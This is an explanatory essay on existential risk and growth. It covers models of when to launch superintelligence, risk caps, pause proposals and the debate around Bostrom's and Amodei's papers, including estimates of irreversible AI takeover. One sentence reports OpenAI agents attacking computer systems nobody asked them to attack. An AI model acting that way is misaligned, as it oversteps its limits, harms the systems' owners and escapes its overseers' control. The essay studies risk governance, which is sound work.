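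A survival chance of 65 percent means a cumulative hazard of about 0.43. Only about 0.03 of this comes before the peak, and the rest comes during the decline, because in the long run the hazard falls by just 0.4 percent a year and takes about 173 years to halve. With a γ of 1.1 and everything else the same, the long-run halving time would be more than 700 years. The 65 percent figure therefore depends heavily on how people centuries from now will weigh safety against consumption.

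Policy also strengthens the case for speed, because a planner who expects faster growth values the future more and so has reason to protect it more carefully even before the growth arrives. A lasting proportional increase in the level of technology can affect safety policy about as much as an equal proportional cut in the planner's discount rate. Philosophers who urge governments to care more about future generations and economists who urge faster growth may therefore be pushing policy in the same direction.

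For transition risk, a responsive planner raises the threshold exponent, above which acceleration becomes dangerous, from 1 to 1 + β/(γ − 1), or 5 with the simulation's values of β and γ. This applies only to brief accelerations after safety spending has begun, and it relies on safety measures that protect against many experiments at once. Monitoring sewage for new diseases does this, since one system can check for leaks from any number of laboratories, but protective equipment doesn't, because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their formula exaggerates the effect, so 5 is a poor guide to how fast it is safe to go.

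### Is the hazard really going to fall?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the Kuznets curve to answer Thorstad's doubts about the time of perils. Thorstad criticised an earlier draft of their model, and they believe the 2024 version withstands his criticism.

It is a serious answer, but it offers a mechanism that could make the hazard fall, not yet evidence that it will. Even with γ above 1, survival depends on safety measures keeping up with new dangers. If β only equals α, catastrophe becomes certain on the planner's best path. Nobody can now measure whether a given sacrifice will protect as well against 23rd-century technologies as against today's.

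The paper's only calibration is to the present. It uses an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that 400 billion dollars of well-chosen spending over a decade would reduce that decade's existential risk from 1.85 percent by at least 0.1 percentage points. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that this spending is only about 0.06 percent of the decade's consumption, yet would remove more than 5 percent of the risk. To match that, their formula would need a β of more than 86, whereas their simulation uses 2. They conclude only that the first money spent on safety reduces risk more than later money will.

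If safety really is that cheap, a sensible planner would have bought it already, so the estimate also counts against the assumption of such a planner. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments fall far short of the best policy, even by the standards of people who care little about the distant future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world was spending about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. They think this greatly understates the true sacrifice because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of safety work done mainly for other reasons.

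A government can also be rich and willing to pay for safety but unable to reduce the risk alone. A reader of Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft objected that competition and war drive existential risk more than the level of consumption does. Two rich countries in an arms race may each want safety and still build the weapons. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, accept that risk can follow a Kuznets curve, except where a lack of coordination prevents countries from reducing it. They add that an AI system's values may become fixed before anyone recognises the danger, in which case greater wealth later would not help.

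Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that bad policy can reverse their result. For a slowdown to reduce total risk, they write, the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting enough to outweigh a potentially large benefit of growth. In their simulation, however, the benefit is small. A 10-year standstill at today's hazard of 0.1 percent a year would add 0.01 to the cumulative hazard and lower humanity's chance of survival by about 0.65 percentage points. Governments would offset that loss if they used the standstill to remove just over 2 percent of the remaining cumulative hazard of 0.43. The model rules this out because its planner already chooses the best policy at every level of technology. Real governments could plausibly achieve that much with 10 extra years of preparation.

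*Existential Risk and Growth deep dive 2*, a review written with input from Trammell, examined the 2020 version. It found some common objections weak and others strong, and advised readers not to change their views much because of the paper. The later model answers some of the criticism, but the next part of the review, *Existential Risk and Growth deep dive 3*, raised a more general doubt that still applies. Abstract models like this work well for some systems and badly for others, and nobody yet knows how well they work for existential risk.

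### Halting growth for a thousand years

Many people find it hard to believe that stopping growth could be more dangerous than continuing it. In the discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, one objector said that a 1,000-year halt intuitively seems safer. Asked why, the objector cited a belief that present technology carries little risk. Ord's estimates seemed to support this, since a world without growth would avoid the risk from advanced AI and most of the risk from technologies nobody has thought of yet.

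Suppose the risks that remain under the halt come to 4 percent per century, and that with continued growth the total risk this century is one in six, as Ord estimates. Humanity's chance of surviving the next 100 years is then 96 percent with the halt and 83 percent with growth. Its chance of surviving 1,000 years is 66 percent with the halt. With growth, that chance is still 83 percent if the danger ends after the first century, but only 16 percent if every later century is as dangerous as this one. Growth gives a better chance of surviving the millennium than the halt does if the risk in later centuries averages less than about 2.5 percent per century. The objector is therefore right about the first century, and may also be right about the millennium if Thorstad's doubts are justified.

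If growth resumes after the halt, humanity will still have to face the dangerous technologies. A thousand-year halt would lower the chance of reaching safety even if humanity used the time to make those technologies perfectly safe, since it would have a 66 percent chance of surviving the halt, compared with an 83 percent chance of reaching a safe world by going straight ahead. A one-century halt is more reasonable. It would raise the chance of eventual safety if the preparations reduced the later one-in-six risk to below about 13 percent.

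Another objection concerns the height of the peak. A contributor to *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* accepted the argument for a society already in great danger but, with advanced AI in mind, thought it probably failed for one at the foot of a very high "risk mountain". Over unlimited time, crossing the mountain is safer than halting, however high the peak, because a constant hazard makes eventual catastrophe certain, while crossing leaves some chance of survival. Over any period that people plan for, the height can determine which is safer. If crossing adds a cumulative hazard of 2, humanity has a 14 percent chance of reaching the other side. Staying at the foot with a hazard of 0.01 percent a year would give better odds for 20,000 years.

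In *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*, Aschenbrenner argues that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety." That is correct over an unlimited horizon if growth will lower the hazard, but not necessarily over a century or two.

### Bringing safeguards forward

So far, faster progress has meant bringing every technology forward by the same amount. Governments and companies rarely do that. They subsidise one field and restrict another. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a simple example in which such uneven acceleration is fatal.

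In one example, the hazard is the level of dangerous technology, which someone can speed up, multiplied by the world's remaining vulnerability, which falls on a fixed schedule as safeguards improve. Vulnerability is proportional to 1/(1 + t)², where t is time in years, and the hazard starts at 1 percent a year. If the technology grows with the square root of 1 + t, safeguards easily outpace it, the cumulative hazard over all time is 0.02, and humanity has a 98 percent chance of surviving forever. If someone speeds the technology up so that it grows with (1 + t) to the power 1.5, the chance of survival is 54 percent after 1,000 years and 14 percent after 10,000, and it keeps falling towards zero.

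The hazard rate also falls every year on the faster path, but more slowly. Someone watching the yearly risk fall would have no obvious sign that the acceleration had eliminated all chance of lasting survival.

The remedy is to change the order in which technologies arrive by slowing down the dangerous ones, especially those that threaten human existence, and speeding up those that protect against them. Bostrom called this differential technological development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down research as a whole. They add that their results don't cover subsidies that lead to risky technologies nobody would otherwise have invented, or that cause risky technologies to arrive before their safeguards.

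In Bostrom's own example, he wanted superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, according to *Superintelligence* (2020), a blogger's summary of a chapter of his book. A superintelligence could reduce the dangers of nanotechnology, but not the reverse. If humanity must make both transitions, this order would give it better protection when nanotechnology arrives. The argument assumes that the transition to superintelligence goes well, and it does not address how soon either transition should happen.

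It also shows why a general argument for growth can't settle whether to speed up a single technology. *AI acceleration*, an essay in the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, used Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 paper to suggest that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all". But speeding up AI while research on controlling it continues at the old pace would be closer to the example with the fixed schedule of safeguards than to a balanced acceleration. The essay also reports a contrasting result from Jones, whose 2024 paper on AI found that people who care a lot about risk should be very cautious about developing it for economic benefits alone, because even infinite wealth might not justify the danger. He made an exception for AI that would help people live longer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their paper is not an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies, since the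 hazard in their model falls largely because growth hastens strict regulation.

Changing the order of technologies also avoids much of the conflict between safety and growth. A contributor to the discussion of the high peak suggested flattening the curve by devoting a larger share of resources to safety without changing growth, and thought that most people concerned with existential risk were already trying to do this. In the three-level example, the cumulative hazard at the normal pace is 0.09. Safeguards that halved the hazard at the second level would reduce this total by 0.03, while doubling the pace of all technology would reduce it by 0.045. Doing both would bring it down to 0.03, so a government does not need to choose between them.

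It is hard to know in advance which research is protective, and then to steer it. The mathematician John von Neumann thought that prohibiting technologies was contrary to the whole ethos of the industrial age, and that humanity would have to adapt as it went. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* argues that even if he was right, he seems to have thought a technology could be delayed for several years. With transformative AI possibly close, a few years in which safeguards advance first could be very valuable.

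## When to take a one-time risk

Suppose a technology is dangerous to introduce but would end the other dangers humanity faces if it succeeded. A government that can delay it for a few years has to decide when to end the delay. Each year of preparation makes the introduction safer but also prolongs humanity's exposure to the other dangers.

Binder published a simple model of this choice in 2021. Bostrom describes it as trading accumulated state risk against a one-off transition risk from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Let h be the background hazard, and let p(t) be the chance that the introduction succeeds if it happens at time t. Humanity comes through if it survives until t and the introduction then succeeds, so its chance is

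V(t) = e^(−ht) × p(t)

Waiting a little longer, by a time Δ, multiplies the first factor by about 1 − hΔ. It multiplies the second by about 1 + (p′/p)Δ, where p′ is the rate at which p is rising. Waiting therefore helps as long as p′/p is larger than h, and the best moment comes when

p′(t) ÷ p(t) = h

Humanity should wait to take the risk until the proportional gain in the chance of success from waiting longer has fallen to the level of the background hazard.

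For example, suppose the launch risk starts at 10 percent and falls continuously at a rate of 10 percent a year. After one year it is 9.05 percent, so the chance of a successful launch has risen from 90 to 90.95 percent, a proportional gain of about 1.1 percent. If the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, this gain is about ten times the risk from waiting that year. The yearly gain shrinks as the launch risk falls, and equals the hazard after about 23 years, when the launch risk is just under 1 percent. If the background hazard is 1 percent a year, the best wait is only about one year, and the launch risk is then still 9 percent.

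| Wait before launch | Launch risk | Humanity's chance if the hazard is 0.1% a year | Humanity's chance if the hazard is 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 year | 9.0% | 90.9% | 90.0% |
| 10 years | 3.7% | 95.4% | 87.2% |
| 23 years | 1.0% | 96.7% | 78.7% |
| 50 years | 0.07% | 95.1% | 60.6% |

With the lower hazard, most of the benefit of waiting comes in the first ten years, and waiting somewhat too long does little harm. With the higher hazard, waiting the best length of time raises the survival probability by only about 0.05 percentage points, while waiting 23 years lowers it by more than 11.

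If the launch risk falls at a steady rate k, the risk at the best moment is h ÷ (h + k). The starting risk doesn't appear in this formula, so a technology that started at 50 percent would need a wait of 39 years instead of 23 but would launch at the same risk. The best wait is longest when the risk falls at a moderate rate. With a hazard of 0.1 percent and a starting risk of 10 percent, the longest wait is about 38 years, at a rate of roughly 2.5 percent a year. If the risk falls at 50 percent a year, the best wait is only about 8 years, because the risk soon becomes small. If it falls at 1 percent a year, the best wait is between 9 and 10 years, because waiting reduces the risk so little.

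### What success has to achieve

The rule assumes that success removes the whole background hazard, h. If success removes only part of the hazard, that part replaces h in the rule. In the example, a technology that halved a hazard of 0.1 percent would justify a 30-year wait, because delay would then add less avoidable risk.

The model also assumes that the hazard would otherwise continue forever, which can lead to strange advice. If the launch risk were stuck at 90 percent, waiting would gain nothing, so under the rule, humanity should launch at once. Yet with a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving the next century without the technology. By the break-even test, it would take about 2,300 years before launching gave a higher total survival probability than never launching. If the hazard would fall anyway, as the time of perils hypothesis claims, launching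 might never give the higher probability.

The best date also depends on whose survival is at stake. A government might face a 1 percent yearly chance of being destroyed, while humanity faces a 0.1 percent yearly chance. If the government applied the rule to its own survival, it would launch after about a year. Humanity's chance of survival would then be 91 percent, compared with 97 percent if the government waited 23 years.

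### How much a year's delay costs

McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives rough numbers for the trade-off with superintelligence. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. That is between Ord's 10 percent for AI this century, which allows for serious work on safety, and the 90 percent or more that McAleese thought possible without it. Each year of research on alignment, the problem of giving AI beneficial goals, might reduce the risk by one percentage point, so solving it would take about 50 years.

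McAleese uses Ord's estimates for the risk added by waiting, which are 1 in 1,000 per century each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and 1 in 10,000 per century each for natural pandemics and for all other natural risks combined. One year's share of the total is about 0.003 percentage points, so a year's delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added.

The better argument for haste is that other technologies, such as advanced synthetic biology, may soon let almost anyone cause a catastrophe. But the non-AI risks in Ord's one-in-six total come to only about 0.08 percent a year if spread evenly over the century, while a rise in the chance of success from 50 to 51 percent is a proportional gain of 2 percent. On these figures, safety research would have to be about 26 times slower than McAleese guessed for waiting not to be worthwhile. The guesses could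 be badly wrong without changing the answer, but the assumption that the risk is evenly spread matters more. If most of the other risk fell within a few years, launching just before them could be safer.

The value of waiting depends on how fast the risk from AI is falling. McAleese concludes that delay tends to reduce total risk when the AI risk is high relative to the other risks, which isn't quite the right test. A very high risk that no amount of research could reduce wouldn't justify launching later, though it might justify never launching.

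### Which technology should come first

When humanity faces two dangerous transitions, success in one may make the other safer, as Bostrom thought superintelligence would do for nanotechnology. Suppose technology A carries a 10 percent risk and technology B a 5 percent risk, and that having A would cut B's risk to 1 percent:

- A first: 0.90 × 0.99 = 89.1 percent survival
- B first: 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5 percent survival

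A should come first even though it is more dangerous, and this would be true even if its risk were 60 percent. A's own risk doesn't affect the ranking, because humanity has to get through A in either order.

This reasoning assumes that A's risk is the same whenever A arrives. Putting A first may mean rushing it, and if rushing raised A's risk above 13.6 percent, putting B first would be safer. B might also make A safer. McAleese suggests that cognitive enhancement could reduce the risk from AI. If B halved A's risk to 5 percent, putting B first would give a 90.3 percent chance of survival, compared with 89.1 percent for putting A first. And if humanity could do without B, facing A alone would give 90 percent. The argument for rushing to A is therefore strongest when B is coming soon and nobody can stop it.

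### Bostrom's calculation for people now alive

Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence uses very similar mathematics for a different purpose. He looks for the launch date that gives people now alive the most expected years of life. Human extinction counts in this calculation only because it would kill those people.

The surgery in Bostrom's analogy is a heart bypass. The patient might live several more months without it and may do well to wait for a more skilful surgeon. Bostrom argues that everyone alive is in a similar position, since 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure ageing as well as disease.

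The analogy fits individuals better than it fits humanity. A person will die within decades if nothing changes, but a species facing a constant 0.1 percent annual risk of extinction would last another 1,000 years on average, and much longer if the risk fell.

Bostrom's simplest model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. He takes the average person to have 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy minus the median age. After a successful launch, he supposes, everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, and so live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

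(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good.

A one-time 97 percent risk of extinction is a terrible gamble for humanity. Even if success removed every other danger, taking the risk would break even only after about 3,500 years, compared with living under a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year.

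### How long existing people should wait

Bostrom then lets the launch risk fall over time. The table gives a selection of his results for the best delay:

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% | Starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
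| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The table's figure of 31.4 years corrects a mistake in the paper, which prints 14.3. A reader who rebuilt the model on LessWrong, the forum where Bostrom posted the paper, found the mistake, and working through the equations confirms the correction.

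These delays are short because ordinary death takes the place of the extinction hazard in Binder's rule. People with 40 years left die at a rate of 2.5 percent a year, which is 25 times an extinction hazard of 0.1 percent a year. If the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch in Bostrom's model is when the risk reaches 18.6 percent. To maximize humanity's chance of survival under the 0.1 percent hazard, the launch should wait until the risk falls to about 0.9 percent. Starting from a risk of 20 percent, the best wait is 8 months for existing people and 29 years for humanity's survival. Humanity has an 81 percent chance of survival with the shorter wait and a 96 percent chance with the longer one.

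Bostrom adds several refinements, which mostly change the delays modestly. If the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay is 9.4 years. Discounting future years of life at 3 percent a year lengthens it to 11.3 years, because a very long life is then worth less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the delay drops to 6.7 years. If people also value each extra year less the more years they have, it rises to 8.4 years, by which time the launch risk is still 21 percent. Discounting matters far more when safety improves slowly. If the risk starts at 50 percent but falls by only 1 percent a year, discounting changes the advice from launching now to waiting 29 years.

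### Fast development, then a short pause

Nobody can launch superintelligence today, so Bostrom also divides the wait into two stages. In the first, developers are still working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas. In the second, they have a system ready but delay deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of the second stage, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it in their work.

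In one set of assumptions, the risk falls at 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI, at 25 percent for the next year, at 5 percent for five years, and at 2 percent from then on. If the system is ready now and the risk starts at 20 percent, the best pause is 1.3 years, ending exactly when the 25 percent period does. By then the risk has fallen to 10.5 percent.

If AGI would normally take ten years but developers could build it sooner, the best policy in the model is to skip the ten years entirely and then pause for the same 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up this policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

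The advice to hurry depends on the burst of safety progress, for which the paper gives plausible reasons but no measurements. It also depends on counting only existing people. The pause that maximises humanity's chance of survival lasts about 33 years, given the same assumptions about progress, a starting risk of 20 percent and a hazard of 0.1 percent a year. It gives a 92 percent chance of survival, compared with 89 percent for the 1.3-year pause. Part of Bostrom's advice still applies, since the first 1.3 years of the longer pause reduce the risk much faster than the later years.

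The best length for a pause also depends on changes in ordinary mortality. Bostrom thinks a sudden change around the arrival of AGI would more likely be for the worse, through new bioweapons or a major war, which would favour a shorter pause. An effective treatment for ageing would favour a longer one. With a starting risk of 50 percent and AGI already available, lowering everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old extends the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years. Halving the 3 percent discount rate as well extends it to about 15 years.

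In another version, developers don't know how dangerous their system is, and they run tests that a riskier system is more likely to fail. The best plan is then a rule for responding to the results instead of a fixed launch date. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. Bostrom notes that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

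He also worries that a pause might push development into secret programmes or less cooperative countries, let hardware improve so much that progress afterwards is explosive, or become permanent. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he thinks current leads are a few months at most. He also accepts that superintelligence may arrive through many small deployments, in which case developers would need to limit risk as they went along.

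### The debate over Bostrom's paper

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the strongest influences on his own views of AI, criticizes the paper's choice of subject. He calls the sentence restricting the analysis to existing people a "deniability clause". He argues that it lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions as mere results of a calculation, while policymakers may still act on them. He thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this analysis first and postponing the one about future generations, which may never appear.

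Bostrom answered similar complaints on LessWrong by saying he wouldn't argue that the interests of existing people are the right standard, or the one he would endorse all things considered. He said they may be one part of a more plausible view, and he thinks it useful to work out what each part implies. Bostrom also writes in the paper that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't cover some of the wording. As one critic pointed out, Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only for people now alive.

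The same critic argued that, by this reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who may live in the distant future. The critic accepted this but noted that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. The critic seems right, and even a little concern for the future changes the results a lot. The reader who found the misprint also calculated the effect of people giving up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the delay grows from 8 months to 11 years. The launch risk drops from 18.6 to about 6 percent, and people can still expect 1,008 more years of life.

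Existing people also care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Jan Kulveit objected on the forum that they want their children to be happy and the world not to end. In his paper, Bostrom argues that people's wish to protect their children, which favours delay, may roughly cancel their wish to save their ageing parents. He conceded that the wish for the world not to end belongs in the analysis of existential risk that he had set aside. Häggström doubts that most people would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent. Bostrom says in his reply to Kulveit that one can analyse how a choice would affect various people's interests regardless of who ought to make it.

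Another objection builds on a footnote saying that the 97 percent could also stand for the share of people who die. The model would then justify killing 97 percent of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that it ignores how benefits and harms are distributed. He added that there may be reasons to treat killing people differently from allowing technology to progress. The two cases differ greatly under the total-survival rule, because a 97 percent chance that everyone dies leaves humanity a 3 percent chance of survival, while the certain death of 97 percent would leave about 250 million people, who could probably rebuild.

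Several readers asked why existing people should risk so much on superintelligence when there might be other ways to live longer. One complained that the paper treats medical breakthroughs as a side case and never estimates how likely they are. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine or cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) would justify waiting longer, but noted that longevity research has been slow and few people choose cryonics. He wrote that if people became safe both individually and collectively, even their own interests would favour a much slower and more cautious pace.

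Running the model again each year would not postpone the launch for ever. The launch risk would be lower after a year, so the recommended delay would be a year shorter, rather than unchanged as one reader feared. The danger of endless postponement comes from the people making the decision. Bostrom suggests that they may shrink from the risk each time the date arrives, or that each new generation in charge may be young enough to prefer waiting.

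## Limits on monthly risk and the total risk of AI development

If superintelligence arrives through many training runs and deployments instead of a single launch, a government has to decide how much risk to allow along the way. One proposal is to cap the risk each developer may take per month.

A cap on monthly risk that sounds strict can still allow a large total risk. If a company runs a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe every month for two years, the total risk is 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 21 percent. If three companies do this and their risks are independent, the total is 1 − 0.99⁷², or about 51 percent. To keep the total for all three below 10 percent, the government would have to cap each company at about 0.15 percent a month.

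A monthly cap can also forbid the safer of two plans. Suppose a developer could run a 1 percent risk every month for two years, or it could run a 3 percent monthly risk for four months and then, because the early work produces better safeguards, 0.1 percent for the other 20. The second plan has a total risk of about 13 percent, compared with 21 percent for the first, but a 1 percent cap forbids it. Like the added-risk rule, the cap judges each month by itself, although it compares the month's risk with a fixed number instead of the baseline.

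A limit of 15 percent on total risk over the two years would allow the second plan and forbid the first. But it would require a forecast of two years of risk at the start, while a monthly cap requires a forecast only for the next month. A developer could also use up most of the allowance early, counting on later safeguards that never arrive.

### Four proposals for slowing development

The figure of 1 percent per company per month is an example from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals that the forecasting group published in August 2026. It describes four options:

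- **A temporary pause:** Companies spend all their computing power on serving customers with existing models, which leaves none for training better ones.
- **Minimum shares of computing power:** For example, companies devote at least 70 percent to customers and 25 percent to safety research, and publish the results of that research.
- **Older models for AI research:** Companies may automate their research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
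- **A cap on risk:** Outside assessors with the same access as employees estimate the risk from each company over a coming period, and the government sets a maximum.

Publication makes the second option easier to enforce, because a company that secretly used its safety share to build stronger models would have to give the results to its competitors.

The group thinks the fourth option would be best if governments could carry it out well, because the others limit speed, which is only a rough substitute for risk. Under a cap on risk, a company could move faster by making its systems safer, perhaps by using a less efficient but safer method. Fixed shares of computing power also add most of their extra time at low levels of capability, but the group most wants to slow the later stages.

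The 1 percent figure comes from a worked example. Assessors expect AI developed at full speed to take 18 months to go from fully automating coding to beating top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover in that time at 75 percent, and think a cap could reduce it to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, a 40 percent total risk averages roughly 1 percent per company per month. The maximum for any one month would be higher, since the early months are probably less dangerous.

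The average monthly risk per company that keeps total risk at 40 percent depends on how long development takes. If three companies each run a 1 percent risk every month, the total reaches 40 percent after about 17 months. If the cap on monthly risk lengthened development to 30 months, the total would reach nearly 60 percent, and the average would have to fall to 0.57 percent to keep the total at 40 percent.

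The AI Futures Project itself calls the threshold "enormously high". The US aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight hour, which is less than one in a million over a month of continuous flight. The aviation limit also rests on far better evidence. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), regulators base such limits on empirical data, but reliable estimates are hard to produce for AI models with many uses and effects on society.

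The assessors could therefore be badly wrong, and companies would pressure them to give low estimates. The group also worries that its cap would reward low near-term risk without encouraging long-term safety research. A company could stay under the cap every month while neglecting work that would make the following year much safer.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gives two reasons. AI systems have begun to speed up the development of their successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody asked them to attack. He thinks a more capable group with similar faults could do catastrophic damage.

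Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models, so an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He wants development to continue, first with outside evaluators inside every leading company, then with common safety standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, and finally with an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

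Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should slow down. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers, but would leave the risks of training more powerful systems and using them inside the company. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter article by Alberto, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and describes hostile reactions from China.

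In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, audits and speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement completely. Amodei still considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that careful work can make the risks very small. The objection matters because slowing down can raise total risk if safety research achieves little in the extra time.

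### What a pause does and doesn't stop

The economist Li Gan models this problem in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, one of four related, unrefereed working papers dated November 2026. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to help derive the algebra and write the simulations, and says he checked all of its output. The main inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments, so the results show what follows from those judgments and are not estimates of the actual risk.

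In the model, the hazard per month is

λ = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

where h is the state hazard of having a model of a given capability in use, k is the transition hazard for each unit of capability gained, and v is the speed at which capability is rising. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both kinds of hazard. The total transition hazard of a given advance doesn't depend on speed, as in the earlier case with an exponent of 1.

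Slowing down without any safety learning can increase the total risk. For example, a total risk of 75 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. If half of this is state hazard and half is transition hazard, each contributes 0.693. Spending twice as long at every level of capability doubles the state hazard to 1.386 and leaves the transition hazard unchanged. The cumulative hazard is then 2.079, which raises the total risk to 87.5 percent and reduces humanity's chance of survival from one in four to one in eight.

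The slower path would be safer only if safety research removed more than a third of its hazard. In Gan's scenario, a month of research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, so just under five months of research before development starts would be enough.

A pause sets v to zero, which stops the transition hazard. The state hazard continues because existing models are still in use, and it falls only as safety knowledge grows. A pause is therefore worthwhile if the knowledge gained during it removes more hazard from later development than existing models add in the meantime.

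In the scenario, judging policies by total survival probability favours pausing early. The first models carry little hazard, and nearly all the danger lies ahead. At full speed, three quarters of the cumulative hazard comes in the last 3 of the 18 months. A one-month pause at the start, with the usual amount of safety research, lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.117. The benefit shrinks as development proceeds, and after about month 16 a pause adds risk, because the current model is very dangerous by then and less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

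This seems to conflict with the AI Futures Project's wish to slow the later stages, when more capable AI could help with safety research. Gan tests that possibility with a 12-month pause that moves computing power from capability research to safety research. If safety research stays equally productive and its results remain useful, the best time to pause is the start, and total risk falls from 75 to 15 percent. If research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge becomes obsolete, the best time to pause is month 9. But total risk is then 27 percent, only slightly lower than the 30 percent from pausing immediately.

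If safety research achieves nothing, the AI Futures Project's minimum shares of computing power raise total risk by 5.4 percentage points in the scenario, and its restriction to older models raises it by 16.8 points. The restriction adds more risk because it adds time late in development, when state hazard is highest.

A pause at the start still lowers the risk by 4.7 points in this case. Computing power keeps growing while the company waits, so the company later passes through the most dangerous levels faster. That benefit could disappear if rapid advances are more dangerous than the same advances made slowly.

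### Keeping both a cap and a deadline

A government worried about foreign competitors may want to limit delay as well as risk. Gan therefore considers a monthly cap together with a deadline, which requires every level of capability to arrive no more than 12 months late. The AI Futures Project thinks China would need roughly that long to catch up if American development stopped.

The scenario caps the hazard at 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent for each. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be about 57 times the cap, so safety research has to halve it almost six times to meet the cap. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the whole reduction takes about 17 months. This looks feasible, since the government can allow 30 months.

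Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Gan inferred the rate from the AI Futures Project's judgment that regulation could reduce total risk from 75 to 40 percent, treating that regulation as a 12-month pause at the start. If the true rate is less than 57 percent of Gan's estimate, no policy can meet both the risk cap and the deadline.

Gan also constructs a policy called "learn then replay" that can keep both. For the first 12 months, the company uses all its computing power for safety research. It then follows the original development path exactly one year late. Because computing power quadruples in a year, the company can repeat the original capability research with one eighth of its computing power instead of half, and it devotes the rest to safety.

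This works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan's central figure. At 69 percent, the total risk is 8 percent. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan doesn't know whether any policy would work. At the central figure, the total risk would be 2 percent with learn then replay and 75 percent at full speed. Full speed would be even more dangerous if safety research were less productive.

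Customers would lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years and all of it over the first two, because the company serves nobody until development finishes in month 30. If the government could be sure that productivity was at least the central figure, a version with 7.5 months of initial research would reduce the five-year loss to 4.1 percent, with the same total risk of 8 percent.

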